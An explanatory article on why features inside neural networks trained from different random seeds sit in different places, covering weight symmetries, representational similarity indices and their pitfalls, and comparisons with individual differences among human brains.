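# How internal features differ between neural networks trained from different random seeds, and the comparison with individual brains

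## Random seeds, learned features and the problem of pointing at them

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network does its task well. Two networks with the same design and training data but different starting weights usually end up performing about equally well, though their internal features match only in part. If a unit responds to trees in one network, the unit in the same position in the other may respond to cars, or to nothing that a person can name.

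This matters to anyone who wants to attach something to a concept inside a network, such as an alarm that goes off when the network represents a planned deception. Neuroscientists face a related question about people, whose brains encode shared concepts in individual ways.

### Activations, features and readouts

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers called the layer's activation, with one number for each unit, or neuron. The list is a point in a space with one axis per unit, so a layer of 512 units has a 512-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space is a weighted mixture of units, such as unit 1 alone or 0.6 times unit 1 plus 0.8 times unit 2.

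A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, either with a single neuron or with a direction in the space of activations. Which to expect depends on the layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how small networks pack features into activations, uses "neuron" only for axes that the architecture makes special, typically by applying an activation function (a fixed nonlinear rule) to each unit separately. Features in such a layer often line up with single units, but they do not have to. Other activations have no special axes, so a feature may lie in any direction. The paper's example is the residual stream, the running total that passes from block to block in a transformer, the design behind most language models.

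One way to build a detector for the concept "tree" is to train the network first, then collect its activations for pictures with and without trees and fit a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained probes on language models to recover parts of speech, sentiment, topic and four other properties of text. They added a penalty that keeps the probe simple, because a flexible probe can learn to match labels even to random activations.

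The other way is a fixed readout, a rule for reading activations that someone sets before the network is trained, such as "signal a tree whenever unit 1 exceeds 1". It needs no labelled examples from the finished network, but it works only if the tree feature forms in the activations that the rule reads.

### What a seed sets

A computer generates its random choices from a starting number called the random seed. In a training run, the seed mainly sets the network's starting weights and often the order of the data. It does not affect the network's design, the data set or the training objective. Van der Wal and colleagues took five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and trained each nine more times with the same code, settings and data, changing only the seeds. Because their software shuffles documents before cutting them into training sequences, each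 run saw the same text divided differently.

Papers also differ in what a different seed changes. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed controls the starting weights and data order in one set of experiments and only the starting weights in the others. The choice seems to matter little for the final loss (the error that training minimises). *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that either source of randomness alone produced nearly the full spread in language models of 300 million weights, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did.

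Some training methods add other randomness. The image generator in *The FID Lottery* (2026) receives fresh noise at every training step, and varying that noise alone spread its image-quality scores more than varying the starting weights or the data order alone. When the same study retrained the model 24 times with every seed fixed, small numerical differences remained because parallel processors do not always add numbers in the same order. All of these figures concern scores, however, and two runs with identical scores may still have the tree feature in different places.

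### Swapping two units

In the simplest example of this, each network has a hidden layer of two units. In network A, unit 1 responds to trees and unit 2 to cars, and the output is twice unit 1 minus unit 2. Network B is a copy of A with the two units swapped, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, so its output is twice unit 2 minus unit 1.

| Picture | A: unit 1, unit 2 | A: output | B: unit 1, unit 2 | B: output |
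|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 3, 0 | 6 | 0, 3 | 6 |
| Car | 0, 4 | −4 | 4, 0 | −4 |

A and B give the same output for these pictures and for every other input. But the readout "signal a tree whenever unit 1 exceeds 1" works on A and fails on B, where it misses the tree and fires for the car. Testing the network's outputs could not reveal this failure. A probe fitted to B's activations works because the fitting puts its weight on unit 2.

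A network with one hidden layer can be written as f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ holds the incoming weights, W₂ the outgoing weights, and σ is the activation function. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains that σ acts on each unit separately, so reordering before σ gives the same result as reordering after it: σ(PW₁x) = Pσ(W₁x). Replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ therefore gives W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x), which equals the original function because PᵀP is the identity matrix. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, defines an exact symmetry generally as a change to the weights that leaves the output the same on all possible inputs, not only the training data.

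The units in a layer of n can be ordered in n! ways, which is 2 for two units and 3,628,800 for ten. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) counted about 10^3498 equivalent arrangements for a plain network with three layers of 512 units, and 10^55109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. They write that the arrangement a run ends in is "determined only by random seed".

Standard initialisation draws the weights of every unit in such a layer from the same distribution, and standard training rules treat the units alike, so before training every unit is equally likely to become the tree unit. If exactly one of 512 units ends up carrying the feature, a readout fixed to unit 1 has a 1 in 512 chance of reading it.

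### Rescaling, sign flips and rotation

Finding the right unit may not be enough. ReLU, the most common simple activation function, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number therefore multiplies its output by the same number. If we divide a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias (the constant added to its input) by ten and multiply its outgoing weights by ten, the network still computes the same function. But the tree unit in network A would then output 0.3 for a tree instead of 3, which is below the readout's threshold of 1.

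Other activation functions allow other changes. GELU and SiLU, smoother relatives of ReLU, allow only reordering of units, according to *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). For functions such as tanh, where negating the input negates the output, one can flip the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues these symmetries and adds some that appear only when a layer has more units than it needs. The simplest example is a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. It changes the layer's activations but not the network's output, so a probe could find a tree feature there that the network never uses. Choosing the version of the network with the smallest weights removes these units.

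A rotation mixes the units together, which can change the output of a ReLU layer even if the rotation is undone afterwards. For example, ReLU turns the input (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the input is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

By contrast, the activations passed between a transformer's blocks, known as the residual stream, can be rotated without changing the model's output if the weights are adjusted to match. The only nonlinear step acting directly on the stream is a normalisation, and the common version, RMSNorm, divides the whole activation by its overall size, which a rotation does not change. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that RMSNorm(XQ)Qᵀ = RMSNorm(X) for any rotation matrix Q, and that the neighbouring weights can absorb both Q and Qᵀ. The same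 rotation has to run through the whole network. Q multiplies the embedding that turns words into activations and every matrix that writes to the stream, and Qᵀ multiplies every matrix that reads from it, including the final output matrix. Models with the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average, must first be converted to RMSNorm form.

Most models with RMSNorm multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, and stretching the axes by different amounts does not commute with rotating them. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that as long as the gains stay in place and differ from one another, the only rotations or reflections the network can absorb are reorderings of the coordinates combined with sign flips. Coordinate 17 of one model may be minus coordinate 203 of another that computes the same function. Multiplying the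 gains into the next weight matrix allows any rotation. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, point out that purely linear parts of a network allow any invertible map, as do the queries and keys inside an attention head.

Sweeney also measured how much accuracy is lost when a network's coordinates are addressed incorrectly. He relabelled the coordinates of a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and moved a small trained add-on for judging sentiment along with them. Accuracy was 0.945 before the move and 0.944 after it when both the order and the signs of the coordinates were carried over. When the order was right but the signs were ignored, accuracy fell to 0.523, about what the model scored without the add-on. Because the test used a single network and no second seed, the whole loss comes from incorrect addressing.

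A network could absorb any rotation, but training does not necessarily pick one at random. If it did, a readout fixed to one direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream would typically be almost at a right angle to the tree direction, with a cosine of about 1/64. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested how arbitrary the axes are. They ran 627 sentences through pairs of language models, matched each unit of one model to its best-correlated unit in the other, and measured the correlation on sentences held back from the matching. Then they rotated one model's activations at random and repeated the procedure. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, with a drop in every pair.

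Most of those pairs compare different models. The one pair that differs only in seed, two copies of Pythia-160M, scored somewhat higher, at 0.30, with a similar drop. So the axes are not arbitrary, but their advantage over a random rotation is far too small for a fixed readout to rely on.

### Differences that no relabelling removes

Unlike the networks discussed so far, networks trained from different seeds usually don't compute exactly the same function, and some of their differences remain after any reordering or rescaling. Theiss and colleagues studied networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR, the task of telling whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, have different signs. Of these, 296 reached a near-zero loss. After removing differences due to swaps and rescalings, the researchers still found six types of solution, in two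 families.

The most common type in one family computes the absolute difference between the inputs, |x₂ − x₁|, and outputs "different" when it is large, while the most common type in the other computes the absolute sum, |x₁ + x₂|, and outputs "different" when it is small. Both types are correct on all four training points but give opposite outputs at (0, 0), midway between those points.

Their hidden units differ too. In the first network, one unit responds to (−1, +1) and the other to (+1, −1). In the second, both units output zero for both of those inputs. The first network therefore has a feature for "the second input is larger", but no probe could recover that feature from the second network's hidden layer.

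Larger networks show the same thing in their behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules give the same answers on the training data. One checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones, and the other checks that the brackets nest properly. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. When given strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but wrong nesting, most networks followed one of these two rules, and a few single-layer networks used only the first symbol. Depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had the most influence on which rule a network followed, so seeds account for only part of the variation. In networks with two or three layers, though, the seed could help determine whether the network counted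 brackets or checked nesting.

Averaging the weights of two ordinary networks gives a rough test of how much of the difference between them is only relabelling. If tree units in one network sit where the other has car units, the averaged network's loss rises sharply, but if the units line up, it should work about as well as either original. Theus and colleagues averaged independently trained transformers before and after aligning them with the exact symmetries. Alignment reduced the rise in loss from 1.69 to zero for image classifiers trained from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and from 4.35 to 0.41 for two small GPT-2-style language models.

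The image result suggests that relabelling explains most of the difference between those networks, while the language result suggests that it leaves some unexplained. Neither shows that every feature in one network has a partner in the other, because the alignment procedure directly optimised the loss of the blended network. To investigate whether individual features have partners, researchers can use direct matching and similarity indices, which score how alike two sets of activations are.

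### The same problem for a genome

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this addressing problem applies to human genes. He starts with an AI that is supposed to value trees. Its designers might want a fixed readout that counts the trees in the AI's learned model of the world. But before training, that model does not exist and nobody knows which circuits will encode "tree" or in what form, so the designers cannot specify where the readout should look.

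On Turner's account, the genome is in the same position as a network's designers. It specifies circuitry before a person has learned anything, and a learned concept such as death probably does not form at a predictable place in the brain. He infers that genes cannot wire up a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear, or one that detects thoughts about family or cheating on a partner.

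Sensory inputs, by contrast, arrive at places that development fixes in advance, so genes could connect a crude detector for cute faces to the cells that carry signals out of the retina, and have it trigger a reward. Turner concludes that genes shape most human values indirectly, through simple signals like this one and through the way the brain learns.

Turner considers whether learned concepts might settle in the same relative positions in everyone, with edges first, then shapes, then people, so that an innate circuit could find "person" at a standard spot. He counters with the case of people blind from birth, whose brains develop very different functional areas. A circuit connected to the place where sighted people keep the concept would miss it in blind people, yet they still care about others. Turner's estimate of the chance that genes can access several such mental events moved between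 3% and 8% as he revised the essay. Some readers replied that an innate circuit might find a learned one by matching its activity, without needing its location.

The parallel between networks and brains is loose, because patches of cortex are not interchangeable the way units in an untrained hidden layer are. The one-in-512 chance depends on that interchangeability. Patches of cortex start out with different connections, and some receive signals from the eyes and others from the ears. Researchers therefore have to measure how much a concept's location varies from person to person, since they can't work it out from symmetry alone.

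## How similarity between two networks is measured

Similarity indices compare two networks' activations on the same inputs. The common ones vary mainly in which differences between the networks don't affect the score. Some give a perfect score to networks that match after a rotation, others to networks that match after a more general linear map. None of them measures whether a feature is in the same place in both networks, so a high score does not mean that a readout built for one will work in the other.

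Let X be a matrix of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for the other network. Before comparing the matrices, researchers usually centre each column by subtracting that unit's average activation.

Four pictures, one for each combination of tree or no tree and car or no car, are enough to show how the indices behave. Let a be +1 if a picture contains a tree and −1 if it does not, and define b the same way for cars. Networks A and B each have one unit for a and one for b, but the order is swapped in B. Network C has one unit for a and one for the product a × b, which is +1 when a picture contains both a tree and a car or neither.

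| Picture | a, b | A: (a, b) | B: (b, a) | C: (a, a × b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and car | +1, +1 | +1, +1 | +1, +1 | +1, +1 |
| Tree only | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Car only | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Neither | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −1, +1 |

The fixed readout "there is a tree if the first unit is positive" is right on all four pictures in A and C. In B, because of the swap, it is right on only two, as expected by chance. A newly fitted linear probe would detect the tree in all three networks but the car only in A and B, because in C no weighted sum of the two units correctly classifies more than three of the pictures by whether they contain a car.

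### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, compares two networks without matching their units. For each network, one lists the distances between its responses to every pair of inputs. The score is the correlation between the two lists, usually a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances.

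The four pictures form six pairs, so each network has six distances. In A and B, "tree only" is far from "car only" and "both" is far from "neither", so their RSA score is 1. In C, two different pairs are far apart, so the score for A and C is −0.5, even though their first units are identical.

*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that representational similarity analysis (RSA) with Euclidean distances depends only on the pairwise distances between activations, so reordering the units, rotating the space or shifting every point by the same amount leaves the score unchanged. If RSA uses rank correlation, rescaling or stretching the space also leaves the score unchanged, as long as the distances stay in the same order. The 2008 version of RSA instead correlated the activations of two inputs across units. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues,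 lists that version as sensitive to rotation.

### The canonical correlation family

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of one network's units and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and repeats this until no dimensions remain. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. A and B have two perfect correlations and score 1. A and C have one perfect correlation, for the tree, and one correlation of zero, so they score 0.5.

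CCA can choose any weights, so its score stays the same under any invertible linear map, even one that stretches some directions far more than others. One argument for this property is that a network's next layer could undo any such map. But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that an index with this property becomes useless when a layer has at least as many independent units as there are inputs. Some weighted sum of the units can then reproduce any pattern of values over the inputs, so every pair of networks gets the same score.

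SVCCA is a variant of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) that reduces the influence of directions along which the activations vary little. It first finds the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and keeps only enough of them to cover a set share of the variance, usually 99%. It then runs CCA on those components. Rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling the activations does not affect the result, but stretching some directions more than others can change which components are kept.

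PWCCA, or projection-weighted CCA, takes a weighted average of all the correlations. The weight of the i-th correlation is αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, where hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of X's units and xⱼ is the j-th unit, both as lists of values over the inputs. Reordering the units doesn't change the score, because it only reorders the terms of the sum. Shifts and uniform rescaling don't change the score either. Rotating X can change it because rotation changes the absolute values. Swapping the two networks can also change the score, because the weights come from X alone.

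### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among inputs, as RSA does, but uses dot products in place of distances. For centred activations, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ||YᵀX||² / (||XᵀX|| ||YᵀY||),

where ||·|| is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The entries of YᵀX measure how strongly each unit of one network varies together with each unit of the other. The numerator also equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of their dot product in one network times their dot product in the other.

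In the four-picture example, the lists of values for a, b and a × b are at right angles to one another, and each has a squared length of 4. For all three networks, XᵀX therefore has two entries of 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √32 and the denominator of CKA is always 32. For A and B, YᵀX has two entries of 4, so the numerator is 16 + 16 = 32 and CKA is 1. For A and C, YᵀX has a single entry of 4, so CKA is 16/32 = 0.5. Yet the tree readout works perfectly in C and fails in B, despite B's higher CKA with A.

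Reordering, rotation, reflection, shifts and uniform rescaling leave CKA unchanged, but uneven stretching does not. Kornblith and colleagues explain the difference from CCA by writing both in terms of principal components. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the components of X and Y, as unit-length patterns over the inputs, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be their variances. The squared version of CCA averages the overlaps ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² with equal weight. CKA multiplies each overlap by λᵢμⱼ:

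CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

CKA weights each direction by roughly the square of its variance. Suppose two layers of 100 units share one direction with a variance of 100. Each layer's other 99 directions have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to anything in the other layer. CKA is then 10,000/10,099, or 0.99, while the average canonical correlation is 0.01. Despite the high CKA, a probe could not recover any of the first network's 99 weaker features from the second network.

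Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA as a similarity index for neural networks and used it to challenge earlier reports that different seeds produce very different intermediate layers. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA picked the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 15.1% for the better version of SVCCA and 11.1% for PWCCA. In transformers, however, all the indices did reasonably well.

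This made linear CKA the standard choice for several years. However, matching layers by depth is much easier than matching features. In the same study, the two copies' last hidden layers each had 64 units but shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, the number of classes the network had to tell apart.

### Procrustes distance and nearest neighbours

Procrustes distance measures what is left over after the best possible rotation. One finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings XQ as close as possible to Y and adds up the remaining squared differences:

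min ||XQ − Y||² = ||X||² + ||Y||² − 2||XᵀY||*.

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Rotations, reflections and reorderings never change the distance. If both matrices are first centred and scaled to a norm of 1, shifts and uniform rescaling don't change it either, and the squared distance runs from 0 to 2. The distance is 0 between A and B and 1 between A and C. For the two layers that share one strong direction out of 100, the squared distance is also about 1, because each direction is weighted by its variance rather than its variance squared. A stricter variant allows only reordering of the units, which suits layers where single units carry features.

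Nearest-neighbour indices use only local structure. For each input, one lists the k closest inputs in each network and computes the fraction of the k neighbours that the two lists share. The score is the average over all inputs. With k = 2, A and B score 1, while A and C score 0.5 because each picture keeps only one of its two neighbours.

If closeness means Euclidean distance, any change that keeps the distances in order leaves this score unchanged, including rotations, shifts, uniform rescaling and some nonlinear stretching. Many implementations instead measure closeness by the angle between activations, and then a shift can change the score. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two models can agree on the order of every distance, and so pass a neighbour test, yet fail a CKA test only because one stretches the distances. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid called CKNNA, which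 applies the CKA formula only to pairs of inputs that are mutual neighbours in both networks.

### Dominant directions, outliers and small samples

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much of a layer they could delete before each similarity index showed a bigger difference than it does between networks trained from different seeds. They removed principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the lowest-variance ones, and fitted a sentiment probe to what remained. CKA reached that point when 97% of the components were gone and the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

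PWCCA had the opposite weakness, sensitivity to the random seed. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two copies trained from different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. Whether this is an error depends on how much the copies really differ, and Ding and colleagues later found that some of the sensitivity reflects real differences in behaviour.

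*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, 2024) found a similar bias by optimising artificial activations to score as high as possible against neural recordings. The activations matched the strongest component first, and they matched the weaker ones much earlier when optimised for Procrustes distance than for CKA. High scores, especially on CKA, did not guarantee that the activations encoded the task as the recordings did.

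CKA can also drop when nothing useful has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) fitted a linear classifier to an image classifier's activations for 10,000 pictures, then moved the activations for one class progressively further away without crossing the linear classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations fell towards zero, although the linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of each set correctly.

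Moving the representation of a single picture far enough also lowered CKA. A theorem gives the value that CKA approaches as the distance grows. That value is about 0.001 for one input of typical size among 10,000, in a layer whose variance is spread over an effective 100 dimensions. CKA falls because the moved point creates a direction with so much variance that it largely determines the score.

Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to change its CKA scores while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they maximised the CKA similarity among all layers, and 85.4% after they minimised it. Ordinary training does not aim for either result, so the experiment is better evidence that CKA can mislead than of how often it does. But they point to earlier work in which a few dominant inputs produced high CKA among the later layers of large, normally trained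 networks.

A more recent test changed 2% of the data points and left the rest identical. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports that CKA, CKNNA and a mutual-neighbour score all fell to nearly zero as the change to those points grew. The drop in the neighbour score is surprising, because moving a few points far away should leave most other points' neighbours unchanged. It would make sense if the test measured closeness by dot products, which make points with very large activations look close to many others.

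Centered kernel alignment (CKA) overstates similarity when units far outnumber inputs. Random activations for different inputs are then almost at right angles, so any two random networks have nearly the same pattern of dot products. With 100 inputs and 10,000 random units in each network, CKA is about 0.99. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a debiased version that fixes this and can range from −1 to 1. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that different variants of CKA give different results on the same data, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

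These problems do not always change the overall results. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found that CKA and RSA scores for brain responses to scenes correlated at 0.91 across patches of cortex. CKA still gave relatively higher scores to a higher-level visual region and lower ones to early visual areas, where the information is spread over more dimensions.

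### Whether the scores track behaviour

One way to judge a similarity index is to check whether networks it places further apart also behave more differently. Ding and colleagues tested indices this way on 100 copies of BERT that differed only in the seed of their final round of training. On one set of trick sentences, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The rank correlation between a copy's distance from the best copy and the accuracy gap between the two was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA.

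When the seeds of both pretraining and final training varied, the correlations fell to between 0.20 and 0.24 on a test with antonyms and to 0.12 or less on a test with numbers. For image classifiers trained from different seeds and tested on corrupted pictures, the correlations were 0.06 or less. Two copies could therefore score as similar on an index even though one fails badly on unfamiliar inputs.

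*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark with 24 similarity indices and six tests. Two of the tests use groups of ten models that differ only in seed. For BERT on a sentiment task, CKA similarity had a rank correlation of 0.48 with similarity in the models' outputs but −0.06 with similarity in their accuracy. The correlation with output similarity was 0.54 for a neighbour index and −0.32 for PWCCA, so models with more similar outputs tended to have lower PWCCA similarity.

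Another of their tests is closer to the question of individual features. They planted a shortcut, an artificial clue to the right answer, in the training data and varied how reliable it was between groups of models. A good index should rate models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation of the groups, CKA and many other indices scored 1.00 for an image classifier. For BERT, CKA scored 0.38 and no index scored above 0.64. At least for BERT, then, similarity scores were a poor guide to whether two networks relied on the same clue.

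No index did best everywhere. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Results also depended on how the activations were prepared. On one graph network, the correlation between Procrustes distance and differences in output was 0.63 when the activations were first scaled to the same overall size and −0.18 when they were not. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which tests new indices on the same benchmark, also finds that performance depends heavily on the task.

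Better indices could not entirely remove the mismatch between similarity of representations and similarity of function, because networks can compute the same function with different activations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows that in two-layer linear networks, either kind of similarity can occur without the other.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating units is enough to push CKA towards zero. Suppose one network has ten copies of the tree unit and one car unit, while another has one tree unit and ten copies of the car unit. If each copy's outgoing weights are a tenth of the single unit's, the two networks can compute the same outputs. Their CKA is only 20/101, or about 0.20, even though a readout of the tree from the first unit works perfectly in both.

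Braun and colleagues report that networks whose outputs must be robust to random noise in their weights have much less freedom in how they represent the task. Two trained networks may therefore have similar activations because both needed to be robust, even where the task alone would have allowed them to differ.

### What a score means for reusing a probe

A high score on any of these indices doesn't show that a probe trained on one network will work unchanged on another, since A and B score perfectly on all of them. The only reliable check is to test the probe on labelled examples from the new network.

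Procrustes distance is more useful for moving the probe to the other network, because computing it also produces the rotation Q. If the probe's weights for X are w, its weights for Y are Qᵀw. When both matrices are scaled to norm 1, the summed squared change in the probe's readings is at most the squared distance times ||w||². *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) proves a related limit on how far the best linear readouts of two networks can differ.

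But the guarantee is weak for small features. Suppose the tree feature accounts for 5% of X's variance, and Y lacks it but otherwise matches X perfectly. The squared distance is then only about 0.05 out of a possible 2, yet the moved probe cannot detect the feature in Y.

CKA and CCA are more informative about fitting a new probe. Harvey and Lipshutz show that both measure how well the best linear readouts of the two networks agree, averaged over many possible tasks. A high score suggests that a new probe will often succeed where the old one did, but the average can hide a complete failure on one feature, as with the two layers that share one direction out of 100. A low CKA does not prove that a new probe will fail, since the networks with duplicated units score 0.20. *Contravariance Theory* reports that high linear CKA implies a good fit by a rotation with rescaling and by regularised linear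 regression, but either map has to be fitted separately because CKA does not supply it.

RSA measures whether two networks arrange the inputs alike, but it does not provide a map between them either. Someone relying on its score of −0.5 for A and C would wrongly conclude that a tree probe cannot carry over. Nearest-neighbour overlap is useful for a different kind of detector, which labels each new input by a vote among the closest labelled examples. If an input has the same neighbours in both networks, the vote is the same in both, and this works without knowing which direction represents the feature.

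## Differences between trained networks compared with differences between people

Neuroscientists often use a trained image classifier as a model of the visual system, and they commonly analyse only one trained instance. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) tested how much the choice of instance matters in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which researchers also use to compare people's brains, so their results are easier than most to compare with findings about people.

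### Ten copies of the same network

The researchers trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer image classifier, and ten of All-CNN-7, which has seven layers. All learned to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten categories. Copies of the same design saw the same photographs in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Accuracy varied little within each design, from 84.4% to 85.9% for All-CNN-C and from 77.6% to 79.0% for All-CNN-7.

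Each copy then processed 1,000 test images, 100 from each category. For every layer, the researchers put the 499,500 distances between pairs of images into a table called a dissimilarity matrix. They defined the consistency of two copies as the squared correlation between their matrices, or the share of variance the two sets of distances have in common.

Consistency was high in the first layer and fell with depth. Averaged over all 45 pairs of copies, it dropped to 44% in All-CNN-C and 71% in All-CNN-7. Ten copies of AlexNet, a larger classifier trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, also became less consistent with depth. Their consistency was lowest in a layer called fc6, at 62%, and rose again to 84% in the second-to-last layer.

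To judge the size of this effect, Mehrer and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves that shared categories but no images. They trained pairs of networks from identical starting weights, one on each half. Consistency fell about as much between these networks as between networks with different starting weights.

Part of the drop comes from how the study measured distance. Its main analysis used correlation-based RSA, which is sensitive to rotation. With Euclidean distances, consistency in All-CNN-C's last layer was 74% instead of 44%. Neither figure is the percentage of features that two copies share. Mehrer and colleagues caution that Euclidean distances also reflect the overall size of activations, which can hide finer differences.

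### Category centres and individual images

Networks can be equally accurate and still differ this much because the training objective only rewards telling the categories apart and does little to constrain how images within a category are arranged. Mehrer and colleagues checked this by averaging the activations for each of the ten categories and comparing the distances between these averages across networks. In All-CNN-C's last layer, consistency was 88% for the category averages and 44% for individual images.

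The centres of randomly chosen groups of images were less consistent than the category centres, so averaging alone does not explain the gap. The consistency of distances between images of the same category fell with depth about as much as it did for all images. For example, two copies might both place cats closer to dogs than to trucks, but differ in which two cat photographs they place closest together. A probe for "cat" is therefore more likely to have a counterpart in another copy than a probe for a property that varies among cats.

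The differences grew during training. Consistency between networks in the last layer was high after the first pass through the data, then fell as accuracy rose (correlation −0.91). After about 50 of the 350 passes, each network had developed its own arrangement, which then stayed largely the same.

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, reduced the differences but did not remove them. The researchers trained ten copies of All-CNN-C at each of nine dropout levels. Switching off 60% of units worked best, raising consistency in the last layer from 44% to 65%. Consistency reached 68% when they also applied dropout during testing and averaged ten dissimilarity matrices per copy. At 80% dropout, even the category centres agreed less, and overall consistency fell.

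Not every task produces such large differences. *Visual perception of liquids*, a study of how networks and people judge liquids, trained 100 copies of one network with different starting weights and data orders. It reports that all 100 came similarly close to human judgements and had very similar activations. In the first layer, their CKA was only slightly below 1. CKA is a different index from the one Mehrer used, so these scores are not directly comparable with Mehrer's percentages.

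### Individual differences in behaviour

Two networks can differ internally without behaving differently. Fung, Ratan Murty and Rahnev (2025), in *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, looked for differences in behaviour on three tasks that people had also performed. The tasks involved 16 object categories (36 people), eight digits (60 people) and judging the tilt of a striped pattern (20 people). For each task and network design, the researchers trained as many copies as there were people, changing only the starting weights.

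The copies had similar overall accuracy on validation data but responded differently to individual new images. The average image-by-image correlation between two copies ranged from 0.20 to 0.84, depending on the behavioural measure. Some copies were reliably more accurate than others, and some consistently favoured certain answers.

A second 2025 study from the same group, *Human-like individual differences emerge from random weight initializations in neural networks*, compared the copies with individual people on the digit task, using three network designs and measuring accuracy, confidence and response time. Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) had collected the data from the 60 people for *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*. They had also built RTNet, a network whose decisions and response times vary from trial to trial. An ordinary image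 classifier has no natural equivalent of a response time because it does the same amount of computation for easy and hard images.

In the comparison, "human-like" meant that each copy matched some people better than others, and that a copy resembling someone in accuracy also tended to resemble them in confidence and response time. Using these matches improved predictions of individual people's responses.

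This result concerns behaviour, so it does not show that a network and the person it matches have similar internal features, or that networks differ from one another as much as people do. The three measures are also not fully separate, because an image that someone finds hard will often lower their accuracy and confidence and slow their response. A match on one measure therefore makes a match on the others more likely.

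### Dimensions that recur in every seed

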